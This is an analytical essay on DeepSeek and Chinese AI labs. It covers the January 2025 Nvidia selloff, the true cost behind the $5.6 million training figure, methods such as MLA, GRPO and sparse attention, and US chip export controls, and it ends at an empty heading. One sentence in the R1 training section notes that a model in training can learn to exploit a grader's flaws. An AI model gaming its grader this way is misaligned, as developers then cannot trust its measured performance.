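Spending on data centres has kept rising, so investors' main fear in January 2025, that cheap training would cut demand for AI chips, has so far proved wrong. Hassabis was also right that the famous training cost of under $6 million was only part of what DeepSeek had spent. But R1 was closer to the best American model than "massive overreaction" suggests, and Chinese labs have stayed near the frontier since.

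### What happened in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company's chatbot app had been out since 10 January and ran on V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek built R1 on, according to Dawn. On 27 January the app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store.

Share prices didn't fall immediately after R1's release. Two days later, on Wednesday 22 January, American AI stocks rallied because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public since December.

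The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, from $142.62 to $118.51, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The drop took $593.7 billion off the company's value, more than twice the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street, which Nvidia had set the previous September. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and the Philadelphia index of chip stocks fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

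Companies that supply data centres lost the most. The chipmaker Broadcom fell 17.4%. Two power companies whose shares had soared on hopes of supplying data centres also dropped, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter, according to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Alphabet fell only 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%. The comparison is rough, because Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Still, it suggests that investors worried more about chip sales than about American labs losing customers. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, said that day that DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips".

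### The $5.6 million figure

The cost came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied the hours its chips had spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
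| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, well within what an H800 can do.

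But the total leaves out most of what it takes to develop a model:

- DeepSeek explicitly excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", meaning earlier work and the trial runs in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes.
- It did not count salaries.
- It did not count the price of the chips. The rental rate covers them only while the run lasted, which was under two months for pre-training. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at, say, $30,000 each.
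- V3's post-training drew on an early model from the R1 series, and the $10,000 for that stage can hardly have paid for making that model.

The figure also wasn't the cost of R1. According to CTV News, DeepSeek published no estimate for R1 until September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The paper's supplement put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, and at $2 an hour per chip, that amount would pay for about 12 days on all of them. The two runs together come to about $5.9 million.

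Reporters often compared that number, which covers one successful run, with estimates for a whole project. McKenna, for example, wrote that DeepSeek had developed its new model for 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent to develop o1. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

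DeepSeek's training was probably cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares DeepSeek's roughly $6 million with the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost to train. The saving is large but far smaller than many of the January headlines implied.

### What Hassabis objected to

Hassabis responded on 10 February 2025, two weeks after the crash, in a Bloomberg interview at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He called the idea that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He said the company "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round".

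He was right about the figure, but DeepSeek had stated the same limitation in its own report, directly after giving the total, so "misleading" is a fair description of the coverage but less fair to the company.

He also said that Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models for the performance it delivered, adding, "We just don't talk about it very much." Outsiders can't check the efficiency claim. Epoch AI's table gives a training compute estimate for V3 and R1 but lists the figures for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 as unknown.

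In Paris, Hassabis's main argument was about accounting, and he mentioned DeepSeek's reliance on Western models without giving specifics. When he repeated the criticism in Davos in January 2026, he linked the exaggeration to that reliance, according to Stellar Moments. The accounting argument is easy to confirm from DeepSeek's own report. The claim about Western models is harder to confirm because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data and denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

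Neither argument shows how large a reaction would have been reasonable. That depends on three conclusions people drew from R1: that it had matched the frontier, that the world would need fewer chips, and that the American lead was gone.

### Had R1 matched the frontier?

R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1. It scored 139.33 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 3 points below o1, which equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The 90% intervals overlap slightly (136.87 to 141.20 for R1, 140.02 to 143.92 for o1), so the two could have been equally capable, but o1 was probably better.

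The claim was more accurate for the subjects DeepSeek had concentrated on. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched or beat o1 on several benchmarks. It solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition and had a higher rating in programming contests than 96% of human competitors. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

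R1 was also ahead of Google's models on the index. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released the day after R1, scored 135.94. Google didn't pass R1 until it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, which scored 144.03. So when Hassabis played down DeepSeek's efficiency in Paris, DeepSeek's best public model was probably more capable than his own lab's. His claim about Gemini could still be true, because a weaker model can be more efficient if it costs much less to train or run.

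However, OpenAI had announced a much stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out, and the version it released in April was more than six months of progress ahead of R1. People who thought DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI were comparing R1 with a model that OpenAI was already replacing.

### Did cheap training reduce demand for chips?

This was the most expensive of the three conclusions, and so far it has been wrong. The week before Hassabis spoke in Paris, Alphabet announced plans to invest $75 billion in 2025. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reports that Alphabet invested $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is a pace of almost $180 billion a year. Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest technology companies together could spend over $1 trillion in 2027, Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese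 AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Nvidia recovered too. It was worth about $3.5 trillion before the crash and $2.9 trillion after it. In July 2025 it became the first company to reach $4 trillion, and in October it became the first to reach $5 trillion.

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips. A lab that learns to train the same model for half the money can still spend its full budget on a better model, and labs competing for the frontier have strong reasons to do so. Models also need chips to answer questions after they are trained. R1 writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it needs more chip time per question than a model that answers at once. If R1 encouraged other developers to build models that reason this way, it may have increased demand for Nvidia's products.

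But hindsight makes the investors look more foolish than they were. A share price reflects several possible futures, so a fall can be reasonable even if the feared outcome never arrives. If investors believed that a collapse in chip demand would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall would mean they had raised the probability of that collapse by about 34 percentage points. That still looks like too large a response to a cost figure that had been public for a month and excluded most of the costs. A fall of 3% or 4% would have been much easier to defend.

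Higher spending also doesn't prove that the spending is wise. If companies earn less from AI than they expect, they could cut their orders for reasons that have little to do with DeepSeek.

### Was the American lead gone?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison doesn't fit well, because the Soviet Union's Sputnik, launched in 1957, was the first satellite, whereas OpenAI had released a reasoning model before R1.

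The American lead then grew from 3 points on the day R1 came out to 8.7 points a year later, in the week of Hassabis's interviews. People who expected China to take the lead within the year were wrong, and on this point the measurements support Hassabis.

Trump reacted more mildly, saying R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). That was reasonable advice whether or not the lead was in danger.

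### What the alarm got right

The best case against Hassabis is that R1 was an early sign of a lasting change, even if investors misjudged its effect on Nvidia. Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, but even after their stall in late 2025 they were only nine months behind. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have all since released models close to the frontier, so R1 was not a lucky result from one unusual company.

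R1 also showed how quickly a strong open-weight model could spread. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, making it the most downloaded open-weight model on the site. Researchers elsewhere also adopted its training method.

American companies now build on Chinese models. Ji and Pedone report that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs to train its Inkling model. To save money, the delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's models for less demanding tasks and Anthropic's for the hardest ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

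On the day of the crash, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, predicted that no major American company would build its AI on DeepSeek. He told investors to treat the fall as a chance to buy, which was excellent advice for Nvidia shareholders. His prediction about DeepSeek may have been literally correct, since these companies chose Moonshot, but anyone who inferred that American businesses would avoid Chinese models in general would have been mistaken.

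DoorDash's arrangement shows how such models can push prices down. If a customer thinks a Chinese model is good enough for part of the work, even if it isn't the best, the American lab has to charge less for that part or lose it. It is less clear how much this has lowered prices. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both better than Kimi K3 and "still the cheapest one". OpenAI may have priced Luna low partly because of Chinese competition, or simply because the model became cheaper to run.

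If price pressure was the real threat, investors sold the wrong stocks in January 2025. Cheap open-weight models take revenue from companies that sell access to their own models, but they can help chipmakers because people use more AI when it costs less. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, while shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, fell 2%.

### The response to Kimi K3

Investors had a similar scare when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Share prices fell the next day, but much less than they had after R1.

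| | 27 January 2025 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the model's release | 7 | 1 |
| Nvidia | −17% | −2.8% (mid-morning) |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| Index of chip stocks | −9.2% | −1.6% |

The July closing figures come from NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026), and the Nvidia figure comes from Choe's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). Losses were larger in Asia, where Taipei's main index fell 6.5% and Tokyo's fell 4%. Shanghai fell 3%, so investors weren't just moving their money from American to Chinese AI.

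Even the smaller American losses weren't all due to Kimi K3. Choe reported that chip stocks had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought prices had risen too far. InternetUA reported that the chip index fell about 10% over the whole week, so most of the drop seems to have come before the Friday. The war with Iran was also pushing up oil prices, and several companies had just reported disappointing results. The crash of January 2025 is much easier to attribute to DeepSeek.

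The slide continued through July. By the 28th, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was 9.5% below its June peak. Axios listed several causes, including Chinese competition, worries about AI spending, and a Chinese memory-chip maker's stock market debut, which suggested that memory chips might be less scarce than investors had thought. Most chip stocks were still up for the year.

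Investors may have reacted less strongly because they remembered how quickly Nvidia had recovered from the first shock. Kimi K3 also gave them little reason to expect lower chip sales, since the model is so large that, according to Weinbach, running it well takes Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, thought the second shock could still be the more serious one. He expected open models to put pressure on the frontier labs' prices, and companies had far more money at stake than in 2025: "We've built a whole lot more." Alphabet's results the following week showed that its quarterly investment had exceeded the cash from its operations by $5.8 billion, so it had less room than in 2025 to absorb a fall in AI prices.

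## Have Chinese labs innovated beyond the frontier?

Chinese labs have invented several methods that other developers have adopted, mostly ways to get the same results with less memory or computation. None has mattered as much as the transformer, and American models produced the most important new results of 2026. Hassabis is therefore right by the standard he named in January, but would be wrong by some lower, equally reasonable standards.

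### Hassabis's distinction

Hassabis distinguished engineering from invention. He told CNBC that world-class engineering is already very difficult and that "China definitely has that". His standard for invention was an advance on the scale of the transformer, and according to Gülen, he said, "I haven't seen evidence of that yet, but it's very difficult."

Hassabis called the obstacle a "mentality issue", as Stellar Moments quotes him. He contrasted DeepMind's "exploratory innovation" with only "scaling out what's known today". On this view, Chinese labs have the skill to invent but use it on things they already expect to work.

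That combines a claim about what Chinese labs have done with an explanation that is needed only if the claim is true.

### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, the best translation programs were mostly recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each. These updates have to run in order, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once can't process all the words in parallel. Information from an early word also has to remain in the summary through every later update to influence the end of the sentence.

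Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary and relied on attention, which compares words directly. For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against every word's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

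Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The calculation runs for every word at once, and the first and last words are as directly connected as adjacent words. But a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

The smaller of the team's two models scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.36 and needed about 23 times as much training compute.

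Even a breakthrough like the transformer used existing parts. Earlier translation systems had combined attention with recurrence, and the residual connection came from a 2015 paper by four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The new idea in "Attention Is All You Need" was that a model could translate using attention without recurrence.

Inventing the transformer didn't keep Google ahead, either. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI lab, recounts how Hassabis undervalued language models while OpenAI committed to the transformer and released a successful chatbot before Google did.

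"Innovating beyond the frontier" could mean at least three things:

- inventing a method that other developers adopt
- reaching the same capability at lower cost
- producing a capability that no model had before

The transformer eventually did all three. Chinese labs have the strongest case on adopted methods.

### Multi-head latent attention

A transformer generates one token at a time, using the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. It stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. In long conversations, this cache can limit how many users a chip can serve.

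Transformers run attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. If a model has 128 heads and each uses a 128-number key and a 128-number value, every layer has to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

Earlier remedies saved memory by making attention heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, and in grouped-query attention, each group shares its own set. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that neither performs as well as ordinary attention.

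DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's internal representation by a learned matrix that shrinks it to a short list of numbers, called the latent.
2. It stores the latent and a small extra key that records the token's position.
3. When it needs the token again, it multiplies the latent by two more learned matrices to produce keys and values for all the heads.

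Excluding the position key, the model stores only the latent for each token, instead of two numbers for every dimension of every head (*Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents*, 2026). With a latent of 512 numbers, the example above needs 64 times less space. This works because the heads' keys and values have a lot in common, so storing them separately wastes memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the results are comparable to those of ordinary attention.

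Azhar and Petrovic toured 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. According to their account in Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), MLA spread across the whole industry within a year. The tour is good evidence of adoption in China, but it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses MLA, because neither publishes its designs.

### GRPO

DeepSeek's most widely copied training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, is rewarded for good ones, and becomes more likely to produce similar answers.

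A reward for answering a very hard question correctly is a stronger sign that the model should do more of what it just did than the same reward for an easy one. The training program therefore needs a baseline, the expected reward, for comparison. The usual method before GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict that baseline. This second model is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

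GRPO drops the second model. It has the main model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question four times, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

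| | One of four is right | Three of four are right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.73 |

A right answer to the harder question is reinforced three times as strongly as a right answer to the easier one. Two further terms keep training stable. One caps how much a single update can gain from making an answer more or less likely, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

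If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model can't learn from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains that a later variant, DAPO, discards such groups. GRPO also often needs many more answers per question than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a small model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%.

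Outside China, Meta used GRPO for SWE-RL, a project that trains models to repair software by comparing their fixes with the ones programmers made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-Bench Verified tasks. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. DeepSeek was still using GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), with changes to make long training runs more stable.

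### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1's training showed how much GRPO could do with a large model. Developers had usually taught models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions, which people had to write or check. DeepSeek suspected that imitation would limit a model to human ways of solving problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, for which the company skipped imitation and applied GRPO directly to V3's base model.

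The training program gave R1-Zero a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task, and collected 16 attempts. Simple rules rewarded each attempt based on whether the final answer matched the known solution or the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning and answer were between the right markers. DeepSeek chose not to have another AI model grade the reasoning, because in long training runs the model being trained can learn to exploit a grader's flaws without giving better answers.

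R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, with 512 attempts in each. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of either.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training, a reward for sticking to one language, and later stages for general tasks such as writing. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to follow.

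The abilities of DeepSeek's R1 weren't new, because OpenAI had already released o1, which was also trained by reinforcement learning. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But OpenAI hadn't published its recipe for o1, and DeepSeek published one that worked. Whether R1 counts as an invention therefore depends on whether that means being first to do something or first to show others how.

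Hassabis's complaint that DeepSeek trained on Western models' outputs leaves open whether Chinese labs have innovated beyond the frontier. If true, it would make R1 weaker evidence of what DeepSeek can do unaided, but other developers could still use R1's method.

### Sparse attention

MLA reduces what a model stores for each token, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. Sparse attention skips most of those comparisons. American researchers were early here too, with designs from 2019 and 2020 that used fixed patterns, such as comparing each token only with its neighbours and a few others. Newer designs learn which tokens to compare, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists several of these, including DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA).

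DSA adds a small component called the lightning indexer, which uses little compute. For each new token, the indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs full attention only on those. At the end of a 131,072-token text, full attention therefore covers one token in 64.

DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where full attention would put its weight. It then trained the indexer and the model together on another 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as the one without DSA and cost much less to run on long texts.

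*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) credits DeepSeek with evidence from DSA that picking individual tokens can save much time. Some engineers had doubted this because chips work best on contiguous blocks. However, DSA's indexer still scans the whole text in every layer, and *IndexCache* (2026) points out that this becomes a significant share of the computation when texts are very long.

Other researchers have tried the method on American models. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) built its own version of the indexer and trained it into four of Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. This shows that the method can be used in other models, but it was an experiment, not a commercial product.

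Like DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team has worked on attention. It added learned gates that can reduce parts of an attention layer's output towards zero. In ordinary models, much of the attention can go to the first token, whatever it is. With the gates, that share fell from 47% to under 5% and training became more stable, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026). Alibaba uses the method in Qwen3-Next.

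### New methods in 2026

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, merges neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers merge small groups of tokens and use an indexer to select the most relevant entries. Others merge much larger groups and use all the entries. In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers compress tokens 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At that ratio, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve their details.

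According to DeepSeek's V4 report, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values, with a million tokens of text. The design makes some other techniques harder to use, including speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and discarding the wrong guesses. The difficulty arises because a compressed key-value entry is valid only for the exact text that produced it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) addresses this problem.

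V4 also changes the residual connection, the route by which information skips past a layer. A 2025 design called hyper-connections split that route into several parallel streams, which the model learns to mix. But the mixing can amplify the signal. If each of 60 layers made the signal 10% stronger, it would end up about 300 times as strong, and training would fail. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to one, with no negative entries, so the streams can exchange information without the mixing amplifying the signal.

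In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced an architecture for agents, which read far more text than they write. The model has 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of the twentieth. The model can therefore skip nearly all of the upper half's computation for most of the text a user supplies. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek based the architecture on YOCO, a 2024 design that already let upper layers reuse what lower layers had stored.

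V4.1-Flash keeps 890 bytes of long-range keys and values per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. For a million tokens, that is 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 389. The saving built up over several years through compression, selection, sharing between layers and storing each number less precisely.

These methods are too recent to have a record of adoption. Researchers have studied and modified the V4 models, but that is stronger evidence of interest in DeepSeek's work than of other developers adopting it.

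None of this replaces the transformer. DeepSeek's V4 report states that the models "retain the Transformer" architecture, and the company described its post-training for V4.1-Flash as having "no algorithmic innovation", with the gains coming from better data and more practice tasks. That supports Hassabis if innovation requires a new transformer, but GRPO easily qualifies if a method that others adopt is enough, and it already did before he spoke.

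### The same capability for less

Lower cost is harder to judge because nobody outside the American labs knows how efficient their methods are. DeepSeek has clearly improved on its earlier work. The base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4 Pro, released five months earlier, but has a third as many parameters and activates a quarter as many for each token.

Azhar and Petrovic reason that Chinese labs have so little computing power that their models should trail the frontier by more than two years, yet the models trail by only six to eight months. They conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling rules predict.

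That range probably overstates how much Chinese labs have invented, because it includes everything that shortened the lag, even methods that American labs published and any gains from training on American models' outputs. It also compares Chinese labs with a general rule rather than with what Google or OpenAI achieve.

Chinese labs have plainly made AI cheaper, but it isn't clear that their methods are more efficient than the best unpublished methods at American companies. Azhar and Petrovic report that V4 Pro costs between an eleventh and a twenty-eighth as much to run as a comparable Anthropic model. But when CAISI compared it with a cheap OpenAI model, V4 Pro was cheaper on some tests and more expensive on others.

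### New capabilities

ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, is the best-known candidate for a Chinese innovation beyond the frontier. Gul ranks it among the most capable systems of its kind. Earlier in 2026, a realistic Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread widely online. ByteDance paused the model's global launch after film studios threatened to sue, and US senators demanded its shutdown.

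Seedance wasn't the first AI video generator. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024, and Google DeepMind has Veo. Seedance shows that a Chinese company can compete for the lead in a field, which is a stronger achievement than following six months behind, though it improves on an existing task and doesn't introduce a new one.

In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each solved five of the six problems. The Chinese systems therefore improved on the best results announced in 2025, but they worked on different problems and benefited from another year of progress.

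Olympiad problems are hard, but the organisers know the answers. In 2026, American labs' models helped to solve problems that no person had solved:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).
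- In October, OpenAI released a proof that a central theory of particle physics, pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems.
- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. It is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

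These results are much more impressive than a perfect olympiad score, but they also relied on people. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, and the experts who checked the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

These examples came after Hassabis's interviews, so he couldn't have had them in mind. They are also weak evidence about the labs' mindset. A six-month lag would by itself produce most of the shortage of Chinese firsts. Labs whose models are generally months behind will rarely be first to a new capability, however inventive their researchers are, unless they concentrate on a narrow field, as ByteDance did with video.

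The American results aren't inventions comparable to the transformer either. They show what the models can do, but the labs haven't published enough about the training to show whether it needed a new idea or just more compute and better data.

### Published and secret inventions

A Chinese lab that releases an open-weight model also has to release the model's design, because nobody can run the model without it. American labs can keep their designs secret, so outsiders see more Chinese inventions than American ones, which makes a fair count impossible.

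The Chinese labs' published methods support Hassabis's critics only up to a point, because an American lab may have discovered some of the same methods earlier without publishing them. OpenAI, for example, released o1 before DeepSeek released R1, but did not publish o1's training recipe. Hassabis knows Google's unpublished methods and may have been comparing them with what DeepSeek publishes. If so, he could be right for reasons that he can't reveal and others can't check.

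Hassabis's critics have a better argument when they say that efficiency gains are inventions. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer partly as a way to get better translations with much less training. Its 23-fold saving in compute was a large part of its appeal, and nobody thinks less of the design for that. The transformer mattered so much because its efficiency let other people build much larger models, which could do things the old ones couldn't.

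DeepSeek hopes for something similar on a smaller scale. The company argues in its V4 report that cheap processing of very long texts will make longer tasks practical and could lead to models that keep learning after training. So far, its methods have mainly made existing kinds of work cheaper.

### Is mindset the obstacle?

Some people in China partly agree with Hassabis. The Huxiu essay concedes that Chinese labs are following a path DeepMind opened and that much of their work imitates or pays tribute to it. Yao Shunyu's January remark about the shortage of risk-takers also lends some support to Hassabis's view.

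Azhar and Petrovic describe a rule that could have the same effect. Several of the labs they learned about accept a change to a model only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. This rule is good at finding reliable improvements, but it would probably reject an early version of a radical idea, which often performs worse than the mature method it might later replace.

But a rule like that can also be a response to scarcity. A lab with few chips can't risk many failed experiments, and it gains more than a rich lab does from each saving. Azhar and Petrovic compare the Chinese labs to Toyota, which developed its production system when resources were short and then outcompeted Detroit. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. On this account, Chinese researchers are as inventive as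 anyone else but work on the problems their circumstances make urgent.

R1-Zero is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the mindset claim. DeepSeek skipped a standard training stage to test a hunch that human examples were limiting models, which is close to what Hassabis means by exploratory research. The residual connection also counts against the claim, because its inventors worked in Beijing, though for an American company. So if something discourages invention in Chinese labs, it may be how the companies choose and fund projects more than how their researchers think.

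Like Hassabis, Lin Junyang of Alibaba doubted that a Chinese company would soon take the lead, but his reason was that American computing infrastructure is, by his estimate, 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

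## How much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips?

The chip shortage is enough to explain the whole lag. The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, and on rough assumptions that difference alone would put Chinese models nine or ten months behind. But US export controls cause only part of the shortage. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones, and for much of 2026 Beijing kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell.

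### Who expected the gap to widen?

CNBC's report on the Hassabis interview included a forecast, not made by Hassabis, that better American chips would widen the gap. investingLive, which summarised the report, and TechCentral.ie both attribute the forecast to "some analysts".

Hassabis cited mindset to explain why Chinese labs had not made a breakthrough. He did not say that chips explain the six-month lag, but the two views are compatible, because an inventive lab can still lack the hardware to train a large model.

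The forecast also goes further than the claim that a chip shortage caused the lag in January. That claim could still be true if Chinese companies later got more chips, which would make the forecast wrong.

### From the first controls to the H20

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. The technology policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chips to slow the links, left their processing power unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of Nvidia's next chip, the H100. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales would undermine the policy, but it didn't close the loophole until October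 2023.

That delay matters for judging R1, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, the best chip Nvidia sold anywhere in 2023, so R1 is weak evidence that a lab can manage without good chips.

The October 2023 package blocked the A800 and H800. It took effect on 17 November and kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

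Whether the government kept enforcing that last part is disputed. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip limits that the Biden administration had issued that January. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms could have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. Trump officials deny that the gap existed, and guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

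Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but has faster memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too. Nvidia seems not to have expected the restriction, since its Chinese sales teams hadn't warned customers, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025). The administration reversed the decision in July and in August agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

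### The terms for the H200

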